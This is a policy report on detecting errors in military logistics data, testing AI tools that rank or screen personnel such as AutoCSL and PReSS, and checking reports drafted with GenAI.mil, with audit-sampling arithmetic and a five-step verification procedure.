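Even a well-tested forecast or supplier model depends on records that few people check. The US Air Force asked RAND how its staff could better detect, evaluate and limit serious corruption of logistics data, whether accidental or deliberate. Snyder and colleagues considered only inexpensive measures that logistics staff could carry out themselves. They reviewed research on trust, motivation and fraud detection, examined existing ways to report errors, met logistics workers of many ranks and tried statistical checks on supply data. They did not measure how many records were wrong or test their full set of proposals in a working unit.

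Every group that Snyder and colleagues met included people who did not believe anyone could alter the data they used. Staff had many ways to report errors, but each covered only certain data or certain workers, and no office saw all the reports. The researchers therefore proposed a central team to look for patterns across the reports, and a confidential channel for anyone without a suitable way to report.

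For data that nobody normally reads, they suggested checks from fraud detection. One uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of the entries in many sets of numbers begin with 1, 18% with 2 and 4.5% with 9. Altered data may depart from this pattern. A set of Air Force prices followed it, but nearly 118,000 records of demand for repairable spare parts did not, so the check can't be used on all data. In simulations, the check detected changes only when they affected about 9% or more of the entries. They also tried a control chart, which flagged three unusually large monthly orders for a rubber seal.

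A Benford's law test would almost certainly have missed the Anniston error, because it affected only 33 items and the depot had nearly 12,000 forecast records. It would also miss the valve shortage, because every recorded figure is a correct count of what the depot issued.

Other proposals rely on staff to spot-check records, keep printed lists of stock and its locations, and practise working without the software. Staff would also call the responsible office to confirm an action that is hard to reverse, such as destroying parts, before taking it. Because these checks slow the work, Snyder and colleagues would increase them as the official cyber threat level rises, and they expected this to bring the most benefit for the least cost. But ordinary mistakes in a parts list can happen even when the threat level is low, so depots need some spot checks all the time.

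To decide where to start, they compare how long an error takes to harm operations with how long staff need to detect it and recover. In their example, corrupted supply data would ground an aircraft after 22 days and recovery takes ten, which leaves 12 days to spare. But if a false stock record has left the depot with only four months' supply of the invented valves and a new order takes six months, the depot will run out two months before the delivery, even if someone finds the error today.

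## Testing tools that rank or screen people

Screening errors are harder to notice than wrong stock figures, which an empty shelf eventually exposes. When software wrongly drops an officer from the competition for a command, the board gives the post to somebody else, who usually does the job well enough. Headquarters therefore sees no loss, and the officer knows only that he or she was not invited.

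### Where armed forces use AI on personnel files

The best-documented tool is AutoCSL, which the US Army's Human Resources Command built to rank officers for battalion command. The highest-ranked officers are invited to compete in a long assessment with interviews. People used to take up to eight weeks to choose them. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023) reports that AutoCSL ranked the files on a Thursday night. Staff spent Friday morning checking the list with the Army's branches, and a general had the approved version by about 2 p.m.

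AutoCSL uses the senior rater's written comments from each evaluation report and the boxes in which two superiors each rate the officer against others. A senior rater may put at most 49% of officers in the top box, so a good officer in an exceptional unit can receive a lower rating before any software is involved.

The Army is also testing AI in promotions of non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* describes a pilot program in which AI checks whether soldiers have the required schooling and job history and screens out those who aren't competitive. The Army would need new authority from Congress to do the same for officer promotions. The Air Force is testing AI to prepare files for its promotion boards, according to MyBaseGuide, a website for military families.

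The Army began using a tool called Recruit 360 in 2024 to review 30 million files on potential applicants, according to Military Times' *Army enlists AI to identify prospective new recruits* (2024). For retention, the Army's personnel chief told Congress that the Army ties incentives to measures of fitness, technical skill and leadership. The testimony, *On Army Active, Guard, Reserve and Civilian Personnel Programs* (Eifler, 2026), describes an AI-driven data model that helps staff build dashboards, but it doesn't describe AI choosing who gets an offer. For assignments, *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) advises the Air Force to experiment with software that suggests posts to officers and candidates to units.

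In August 2026 the software company Salesforce said that the Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for sensitive work. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the platform holds an authorisation for sensitive unclassified missions. Such an authorisation concerns data security and does not measure how often an agent handles a personnel file correctly.

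### What RAND tested for the Air Force

RAND researchers built the Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS) to predict the decisions of Air Force boards. *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes how they broke performance reports into individual terms, recorded which terms each officer's reports contained, and fitted models to past decisions, including promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel. Simple models did about as well as deep learning, a more complex method whose reasoning is hard to inspect. With a simple model, a tester can see which phrases raised or lowered an officer's score.

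*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended PReSS to enlisted personnel and recommended that the Air Force adopt it.

| Work | Data | Model | Reported accuracy | Safeguards used or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army AutoCSL (DefenseScoop) | About 300,000 past evaluations | Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 96.4% of evaluations scored within half a point of a human | Branches can add officers, and staff keep race, gender and branch data for bias checks |
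| First PReSS (Schulker and colleagues) | Text of officers' performance reports | Simple linear models, compared with deep learning | "High", and similar for both | Readable key terms and summaries of a file's strong and weak points |
| Updated PReSS (Hyde and colleagues) | Performance reports and administrative records | Models using text, records or both | "High", and best with both | Reasons for predictions and regular data updates |

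An approver needs to know how many of the people a tool would remove deserved to stay, so "high" accuracy is too vague. RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* concludes that the Air Force can't confidently apply these systems without a way to test their safety. In the companion volume *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) define safe as accurate, fair and explainable. They want the Air Force to publish acceptable limits for each type of use and to start with limited cases before it gives software more influence or applies it to more important decisions.

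### A missing field

A personnel tool can fail because of errors in the records it uses, even if its model works correctly. Eifler testified that the Army's main personnel and pay system has absorbed more than 23 older systems, and that the Army plans to shut down 20 more in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. During each transfer, a course certificate or past posting can end up in the wrong field or disappear. If a tool reads a blank as "course not completed", the soldier looks ineligible, and the record looks the same as that of someone who didn't take the course.

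To check whether a tool ranks people lower when their files are incomplete, testers can take a few dozen complete files, delete one field at a time and see how far each person's rank falls. If removing a certificate drops someone 300 places, the tool should send any file without one to a clerk instead of ranking it. Errors about schooling are easier to count than errors about merit because schools have records of who passed.

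### A copy of past boards

AutoCSL's 96.4% measures agreement with human scorers, who were sometimes wrong. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the team, told DefenseScoop that the team had found cases where a reviewer missed something or scored too harshly, and where the algorithm's score was fairer. A high match shows that the tool reproduces the boards' judgement, including any errors in it.

The figure also applies to single evaluations. If each officer has ten (an invented number) and errors are independent, about 31% of officers would have at least one score off by more than half a point. The other nine scores would dilute most of those errors, but an error could decide the outcome for an officer close to the cut-off.

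Past decisions also reflect conditions that no longer hold. The US Army shrank by over 17% between 2010 and 2016, and Evans (2018), in *Simulation-Based Analysis and Optimization of the United States Army Performance Appraisal System*, notes that promotion rates to lieutenant colonel in 2015 and 2016 were the lowest in two decades. A model trained on those years would learn that some good files fail. Similarly, Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, point out that because the services once barred women from combat posts, a model could learn from old records that women don't advance in them.

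### A stand-in for something the tool isn't supposed to use

The Army did not train AutoCSL on race, gender or branch. Yet Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the Human Resources Command, said that one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because their evaluations used different wording. People had to add back more than 30 officers. The wording had acted as a stand-in for branch, so branch still affected the results even though the Army had deleted that field.

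Other information in a record can reveal protected traits in the same way. *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* (Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reader can infer race or gender from a career history, for example from a combat role held when only men could serve in it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) left out race, ethnicity and sex when they predicted retention and promotion from the records of 45,006 Navy officers. This stops a forecasting model from using those fields directly, but other fields can still carry some of the same information. Testers therefore need the sensitive data, kept apart from the model, to compare its errors across groups.

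According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Rampy said the number of wrongly excluded officers had since fallen to fewer than five a year because the Army retrains the algorithm. That is encouraging, but the count includes only officers whom somebody noticed and nominated. An officer with a strong file but no well-placed supporter could be wrongly excluded without being counted. The count would also fall if branch staff came to trust the list.

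### Nobody sees how the rejected would have done

Any tool that ranks or screens people leaves censored records, as in the promotion-screen example, because the records cover only the people the tool lets through. If a tool wrongly rates a type of officer as weak, the Army stops selecting them and never collects the evidence that would correct the rating.

Training a model only on the people who were selected can also give misleading results. Suppose an officer school accepts applicants with low test scores only if they have outstanding references. The low scorers who get in may do as well as students with high scores. A model trained on the school's graduates would then give test scores no weight and would accept low scorers with ordinary references.

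Retention predictions are hard to test once the Army acts on them. If a model predicts that a sergeant will leave, the Army offers a bonus, and the sergeant stays, nobody knows whether the bonus worked or the prediction was wrong. The Army met 110% of its retention target for regular soldiers in fiscal year 2025, but that total doesn't measure whether the incentives went to people who would otherwise have left.

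The most direct remedy is for the Army to invite a few dozen randomly chosen officers from just below AutoCSL's cut-off, without telling the assessors which ones they are. If they pass the assessment about as often as officers just above the line, the ranking isn't distinguishing between good and bad candidates at that point. This takes up assessment places but puts nobody unqualified in command, because the assessors still decide. Calkins and colleagues recommend collecting another missing outcome, how satisfied officers and their units are with each assignment. Without it, a tool that suggests posts can learn only which assignments people made.

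### Six files out of 400

All figures in this example are invented. A tool removes 400 of 1,000 NCO files before a promotion board reads the other 600. Six of the 400 belong to soldiers the board would have selected. An inspector reads 20 of the removed files, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong.

The inspector had only about a 27% chance of finding any of the six. The chance that a random 20 files contain none of them is

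380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × 377/397 × 376/396 × 375/395 ≈ 0.73

In each fraction, the numerator is the number of places still free outside the sample, and the denominator is the total number of places still free. The inspector must read 157 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong removal.

| Removed files read | Chance of finding at least one of the six | Average number found |
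|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 0.3 |
| 157 | 95% | 2.4 |
| 400 | 100% | 6 |

A clean result from 20 files is weak evidence, since it would be unsurprising even if the tool had wrongly removed 20 soldiers. A clean result from 157 files would be good evidence that it had wrongly removed fewer than six. But an audit of that size can help judge the tool without finding everyone it wrongly removed. If there were six such soldiers, the audit would find two or three of them on average. To be 95% sure of finding all six, the inspector would have to read 397 of the 400 files, and the tool would then have saved almost no work.

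Inspectors can do better if they know where errors are likely. If five of the six errors are among the 100 files closest to the cut-off, reading 45 of those files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a soldier whose certificate is missing may be at the bottom of the ranking, so they should also read some of the other files.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose the board would have selected 300 of the 1,000 soldiers, including 20 from a small technical branch. If the tool misses six of the 300, its error rate is 2%. If four of those six are from the small branch, the rate there is 20%, compared with 0.7% for everyone else. A random sample would include only a few files from that branch, so the inspector should read all of the branch's removed files. Even then, 20 soldiers is a small group, and the tool's long-run error rate for the branch could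 be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Results from several years would narrow that range.

### Comparing the tool with a human board

Human boards are an imperfect standard. Gelder and colleagues' fictional but realistic account of a promotion board describes members who have too many files to digest in the time available. The files are also inconsistent. Military Times' *Some officers still promoting thanks to loopholes in background checks, study says* (2022) reports RAND's finding that commanders respond differently to the same misconduct, and their response determines whether it appears in the promotion file. If a commander's response keeps it out of the file, neither a board nor an algorithm can consider it. Some officers also told GAO that overused or misused narrative in evaluations can obscure how well someone performs.

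Eliezer and colleagues interviewed 131 people and studied what happened when the services removed photographs or an indicator of minority status from the files that promotion boards see. They found no significant effect on the promotion rates of minority officers and little evidence of bias in the boards themselves. Interviewees suggested that disparities arise earlier, in assignments, evaluations and discipline. A model learns from those records, so it can pass on earlier unfairness even if it copies a fair board exactly.

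The main argument for software is that an organisation can examine it. In *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) recommend using algorithms to assist human decisions. They don't consider human-only decisions preferable, because people can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet stated goals. Testers can run 10,000 altered files through a model in an afternoon, but they couldn't ask a board to review that many. But the goals conflict. Gelder and colleagues explain that a model can't close every kind of gap between groups at once, and that correcting for such gaps may be lawful only in limited circumstances.

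Software isn't always consistent either. A trained random forest gives the same file the same score every time, but a language model may not. In Yorke's civilian test on parliamentary questions, eight setups of one model were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. Even with the setup unchanged, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once in five runs. If an office screened files this way, the choice of setup could determine who reached the board, with little change in accuracy.

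A fair comparison gives the tool and human screeners the same task and the same information. Suppose, with invented figures, that two full boards separately read the same 1,000 files, and 255 soldiers are selected by both. Those 255 are the reference group, which leaves out any soldier only one board chose. The screeners and the tool then each remove 400 of the 1,000 files. If the screeners remove nine of the 255 and the tool removes five, the tool may be better, but a difference that small could easily be chance, so testers would have to repeat the comparison over several boards.

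If the two boards each selected 300 soldiers and agreed on only 255, then 15% of each board's choices depended on who was sitting on it. Critics should not expect a tool to agree with a board more often than two boards agree with each other. The pattern of errors also matters, because a tool that misreads one branch's wording will misread it for every officer in the branch until somebody retrains it. Different boards make different mistakes, so an officer whom one board overlooks may do well before the next.

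### Ordering, summarising, recommending and excluding

The risk of a personnel tool depends largely on what the board can still see. RAND's first study of the subject, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?*, found that concerns about fairness and privacy were greatest where a system's output would alter officers' careers.

| Use | How an error stays hidden | Evidence needed before approval |
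|---|---|---|
| Ordering files | Tired readers give a good file near the end less attention | Votes on the same files in the tool's order and in random order |
| Summarising files | The summary omits an achievement, and nobody opens the full file | Votes on the same people from summaries and from full files |
| Recommending people | The board accepts a wrong recommendation | Votes with and without recommendations, including some that are wrong on purpose |
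| Excluding people | Nobody on the board sees the file | Blind reading of a large sample of removed files, and outcomes for some people admitted below the cut-off |

For all four uses, testers should report error rates for each branch, sex and ethnic group, and for people with unusual careers. For ordering, that means checking whose files the tool tends to put last. Exclusion is the hardest use to reverse and ordering is the easiest, since the board can reshuffle the files.

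Since 2013, Defense Department policy has allowed promotion boards to consider automated summaries of an officer's record. Schulker, Walsh and colleagues advise the Air Force to prioritise software that summarises written records. That is a sensible place to start if board members have time to open the original records.

Replacing a first human board with a tool also removes the tool's source of new examples. If people no longer score the weaker files, later versions must learn from old scores or from the tool's own scores. The Army planned to retrain AutoCSL each year on the latest evaluations. For that retraining to correct the tool's errors, people would need to keep scoring a random sample of those evaluations by hand.

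### Notice, reasons and correction

The people who lose most from a wrong exclusion can't easily notice it. Most candidates for a competitive post don't get it, so rejection looks normal. Officers can't see their rivals' files, and potential recruits whom Recruit 360 ranks low never learn that a recruiter might have called them. The stakes can be high for officers, because US law generally ends their service after boards pass them over for promotion twice, as Evans explains.

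A civilian case shows what can happen when an agency relies on people to object. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software called MiDAS to look for mismatches between benefit claims and employers' records. The agency treated many of these mismatches as fraud without human review. It often sent questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and it could count a failure to answer as evidence against them. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

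The Michigan claimants found out when money disappeared, but an officer who is never invited gets no such signal, so the organisation has to notify them. Civilian departments have the same problem. Oliverio (2026), in *VA uses hundreds of AI systems*, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 215 high-impact uses of AI and that veterans may not know when one is involved.

Notice is most useful before the decision. Under the procedure that Gelder and colleagues describe, candidates are responsible for making sure their files are accurate and complete. They can't do that unless they know what data the tool reads. A soldier who sees a scanned certificate in the file would think the file complete, even if the tool reads a separate database field that is blank. Each candidate should therefore see the extracted data some weeks before the ranking, with time to correct it.

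The reasons given for a score have to be specific enough to check. A soldier who reads "no record of the advanced leaders' course" knows what to send in, but one who reads "score below threshold" does not. Scores based on wording are harder to explain, and explaining them shows raters which phrases raise scores. Raters will then put those phrases in every report, and the phrases will stop identifying good officers. The organisation could avoid some of this by telling individuals about facts in their files and letting independent testers examine the vocabulary.

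After correcting a record, staff also need to rerun the ranking with the right data and, if the person would have passed, put the file before a board. US law already provides special selection boards for officers whom a promotion board missed or passed over because of a material error. Staff should also search for everyone else whose record has the same fault. If one soldier's certificate was lost in a transfer between databases, others from the same course probably lost theirs too, and most of them won't complain.

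Individual complaints would probably never have exposed the problem with the intelligence officers, because each officer could have received a complete and accurate file, a truthful explanation and an ordinary-looking score. Only someone who compared the whole branch with the others could have seen the fault, so the Army needs to publish, or at least review, invitation rates by branch before the general signs the list.

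## Checking reports, summaries and contract work written with AI

A report written with AI is harder to check than the output of a ranking tool, which gives each officer one score that a tester can compare with a board's decision. A report to Congress may contain hundreds of claims, and a wrong one looks just like the correct ones around it. Somebody has to check each claim, which uses up part of the time that AI saved in writing the report.

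### GenAI.mil

The US military's main tool for this work is GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department opened on 9 December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini models. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons ended the plan. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), staff can upload files, get answers drawn from them, search the web and request longer research reports.

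Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Later figures conflict. In September, a senior research official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The same week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week. That is more than Mazol gave for the platform's whole history, so his total may have been out of date. Many users probably do little with it, since in May the department counted 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, an average of about 44 each since the launch.

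Staff may use the platform for unclassified work, including controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Vincent lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the intended uses of ChatGPT. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), the department added ChatGPT after months of security testing. All three companies' models are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data but, as with the Salesforce agents, that clearance covers data security, not accuracy.

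### Reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took the part of an employee who has to report to Congress every year when he spoke at a think tank in June 2026 (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). He said the employee loads all the papers into the system, and a report that would have taken 200 hours of staff time takes five. Michael may have had a real office in mind, but he didn't name a report or describe any measurement.

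The interviewer, Dan Patt, asked about hallucinations (statements a language model makes up) and about how engaged staff are if they hand their work to a model. Michael replied that 50,000 people (about 3% of the 1.5 million users he reported) had signed up for an hour-long training course, that the department had written clear policies, and that the same rules applied to a web browser. He did not mention anyone checking a draft. The browser comparison works for rules about what staff may look up, but not for reports written in the department's name, because a browser does not write them.

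Another official, Jacob Glassman, gave a similar account in April, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). An understaffed team had to write a report for Congress, and Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the platform's efficiency gains, any more than for the move from typewriters to word processors.

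Neither official disclosed whether the hours included checking, who compared the text with its sources, how many errors they found, or whether Congress knew that AI had helped write the reports. The teams may have checked their drafts carefully, but nobody outside the department can find out without the names of the reports.

### Five kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | How to expose it |
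|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | A report cites an audit that does not exist | Open the cited document |
| Dropped qualification | "Deliveries will recover by March if the strike ends" loses its last four words | Read the original passage |
| Outdated regulation | A contract file applies a spending limit that changed last year | Look up the rule now in force |
| Wrong figure copied onward | A draft gives 421 repairs as 412, and a budget request repeats it | Recalculate from the original table |
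| Text without thought behind it | A risk assessment lists "supply delays" and "staff shortages", which would fit any project | Ask the responsible officer to explain the risks |

An invented audit is the easiest of these errors to catch, because the checker looks for it and finds nothing. An outdated regulation is harder to catch, since the document exists and the quotation may be exact. The Pentagon's AI office is moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, its policy search tool, into GenAI.mil. This will give the models access to more than 50,000 policy documents, which should reduce guessing about rules. It will help with outdated rules only if somebody removes or marks each document when a new version replaces it.

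The last kind is hardest to detect because every sentence may be true. Custom agents, which are programs built for particular tasks, could spread it. Staff had built 100,000 of them with GenAI.mil by April, and an agent that fills in a risk section with the same few sentences will do so for every office that uses it.

### How often models make these errors

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citations in AI-written reports, using research questions rather than military files. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports on 130 questions. A program then split each report into claims and retrieved the page cited for each claim. The researchers tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

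| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A checker who only clicks on the links would find almost nothing wrong with any of these reports. But the right-hand column probably overstates the number of false claims. A claim failed if the linked page did not mention it, even if it was true. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link. Another language model judged whether each page supported its claim, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of those judgements by hand.

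The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use the search tools. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. A longer list of sources therefore does not mean a report is more reliable.

Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also summarises a test of 100 tasks that people had given to the AI search company Perplexity, in which the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy. In a third test, 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims. The results depend on the questions, the models and how strictly the researchers judged support, so an office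 can't take its own error rate from any of these tests.

Outright invention of references has become less common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder asked two models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were entirely fictitious, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Many of the fictitious references combined a real author's name with an invented title, so a checker who recognises the name may not check that the work exists.

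In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The summaries often dropped qualifications, turning a limited finding into a general one, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. The ten models they tested are now old.

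AI can also damage documents when it edits them, as Laban and colleagues showed in their experiment with repeated edits. The best model they tested kept documents at least 98% intact after 20 edits in only 11 of 52 fields. Most models managed this only with Python code, and they did worse on ordinary prose and on documents such as earnings statements. Giving four of the models tools to open and edit files lowered their scores by another six points on average. Models also did more damage when the folder contained irrelevant files, as office drives often do.

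Stronger models have appeared since all of these tests, but a model's size or age is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 supported 69% of its claims, while the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.6 supported 54%. Harper reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants to match models to tasks more carefully to save computing power. An office whose platform switches to a model that uses less computing power should repeat its own tests, because accuracy could rise or fall.

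### Cases from government work

The best-known case involving contracts comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian department. In 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a tool that used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages. The model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend acting on the code's output without further checks.

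Each of those valuations could look normal by itself, since a large department signs $34 million contracts. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same number more than a thousand times.

DOGE also used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity programmes, again in civilian government. According to court documents described in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), one museum lost a $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning.

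Errors can also appear in work that a government has paid for. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report on welfare rules for an Australian civilian department. An academic had noticed references to publications that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department had published the original without catching the errors. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI and to supply their sources with the report.

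The closest military example is an anecdote from Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium that develops radio technology for the Defense Department. Kochan said at the Hudson Institute event that a new security tool on the government's email had removed attachments from messages to Kochan's organisation without the senders realising. Kochan called the tool a language model but gave no technical details to confirm this, and an ordinary filter could cause the same problem.

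### A checking procedure

Few offices need to fully check a canteen notice. Britain's directive exempts ordinary office tools only when the resulting document is low-risk, which rules out a report to a legislature. For documents that inform spending, safety or somebody's career, the following five steps address the errors in the table above.

1. **Fix the sources before drafting.** The office lists the documents the model may use, with the date and version of each, and turns off web search. Someone who knows the subject confirms that every regulation on the list is still in force. If the draft needs another source later, a person adds it to the list.
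2. **Tie each claim to a passage.** The checker notes the document, page and sentence behind every factual claim, then reads the surrounding paragraph for words such as "if", "estimated" and "except". A claim without a passage comes out of the draft until somebody finds support for it.
3. **Recalculate the figures.** The checker works from the original table in a spreadsheet, not from the draft or last year's report, and checks units, dates and totals.
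4. **Search the sources for omissions.** A second person reads the main sources before seeing the draft and writes down their most important findings and warnings. This person then looks for each of them in the draft. Checking only the sentences in a draft can't reveal what it leaves out.
5. **Record the check.** The file names the checker, the model and the source list, and shows which claims the checker examined and what changed. "Reviewed by staff" is not enough, because it does not tell a later reader whether anyone opened the sources.

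The fourth step matters most for summaries, because their readers usually won't open the original. In contract work, the checker should also compare quantities, delivery dates and clauses with the signed requirement, since a supplier will deliver what the contract states even if the office meant something else. If an office can't check every claim in a long report, it can check every claim that supports a recommendation and a random sample of the rest.

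AI can speed up the second step by suggesting where a passage might be, but a person should read the passage. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and other general methods for judging how much a document had changed. The resulting scores explained at most a quarter of the variation found by purpose-built programs, which break a document into parts, such as the quantities in a recipe, and compare them one by one. An office could write a similar program itself for structured documents like parts lists.

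### How much of the 195 hours remains

Michael's figures imply a saving of 195 hours per report. The table uses invented hours for checking and assumes that his five hours include no checking, though he did not say whether they do.

| Hours of checking | Total hours with AI | Hours saved | Share of the claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 195 | 100% |
| 20 | 25 | 175 | 90% |
| 60 | 65 | 135 | 69% |
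| 120 | 125 | 75 | 38% |

Checking a long report could plausibly take 60 hours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report makes 120 factual claims, 40 of which are calculated figures. Finding and reading the source passages takes 15 minutes per claim, or 30 hours in total. Recalculating the figures takes half an hour each, or 20 hours in total, and reading the sources for omissions takes another 10 hours.

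The checker then has to correct the claims that the sources don't support. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the best model's rate of unsupported claims was 23%. At that rate, the checker would have about 28 claims to correct, and spending an hour on each would reduce the saving from 135 hours to 107. At GPT-5 Mini's rate of 61%, there would be about 73 claims to correct, and the saving would fall to 62 hours. A model that works only from a short list of supplied documents may do much better than either.

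To be fair to AI, the comparison should also include the time needed to check reports written without it, since people make mistakes too. If the office would have spent 20 hours checking such a report, the old method took 220 hours in total, and AI with 60 hours of checking saves 155. Offices can get their own figures by recording the hours spent on a few reports written each way and checked to the same standard. Glassman is right that the overall effect of a general tool is hard to measure, but it isn't hard to measure the hours spent on one report.

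Even with careful checking, AI therefore saves substantial time in most of these cases. The saving disappears only when checking and corrections take 195 hours more than they would for a report written by hand. An office that skips the check saves at most a few more weeks of one person's time per report, but it sends Congress claims that nobody has compared with the evidence.

### Lost judgement and unread reports

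Rogelberg cites GAO figures showing that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Defense Department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If all 1,400 resembled Michael's example and needed 60 hours of checking, AI would save 189,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 105 people. Without AI, Glassman's team might have produced a late or thin report, so a checked AI draft could well have served Congress better. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, praised the speed and scale of the GenAI.mil rollout and credited officials with managing to "suppress institutional naysaying".

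That last achievement makes silent errors harder to catch, because they usually come to light when somebody doubts a result and speaks up. On launch day, staff also saw a message on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI", according to DefenseScoop, and Glassman described the workforce as "pressurized to use it". An employee who spends 60 hours checking a draft that took five hours to produce may look slow unless managers have asked for the check and allowed time for it.

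Some reports may go largely unread, but an AI error left in one can still cause harm later because the report stays in the files. Michael's imagined employee loads "all the papers" into the system each year, and those would probably include last year's report. The AI could then copy an unchecked figure into the next draft, and after a few years the figure would appear in several official documents that seem to confirm one another. If a report really has no readers, asking Congress to drop the requirement would save all 200 hours.

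Patt's question about engagement matters because checking a report can't fully replace what an officer learns by writing it. Suppose one depot reports 90% of its trucks available and another of the same size reports 60%. An officer who writes the report without AI has to explain the gap, so he calls both depots and learns that the first counts trucks awaiting repairs as available. A model may just report an average of 75%. That figure has a source and the arithmetic is correct, so it passes the second and third steps of the procedure. The fourth step won't catch the problem either, because neither depot states in its report how it counts trucks.

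Travel forms and routine job descriptions require little judgement, so staff can reasonably leave most of the writing to AI. For a report that contains an assessment, the responsible officer could first write half a page, without AI, on what has changed since last year, why, and what remains uncertain. The officer would then have to look at the depots' figures before reading a fluent AI draft that could make problems in them easy to miss, and the checker would have an independent account to compare with the draft.

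## When human review catches errors

The usual safeguard for an AI system is a person who approves its output. A planner approves the parts order, an officer signs the readiness report, and a general signs the list of officers chosen for command. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

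A signature shows only that somebody had the chance to object. To catch an error, a reviewer needs time to examine the output and access to information that does not come from the AI, such as the original form or a shelf count. The reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse the output, and must encounter errors often enough to keep looking for them.

Authority matters in a hierarchy, although the experiments described below provide little evidence about it. The Ministry of Defence requires its organisations to create a culture where people of any rank feel safe discussing an AI system's problems. It also wants training to include unusual cases that force staff to go back to other ways of working, so they learn when to trust the system.

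### People checking AI's work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In the experiment closest to office work, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them, with errors modelled on those that language models had made in earlier work.

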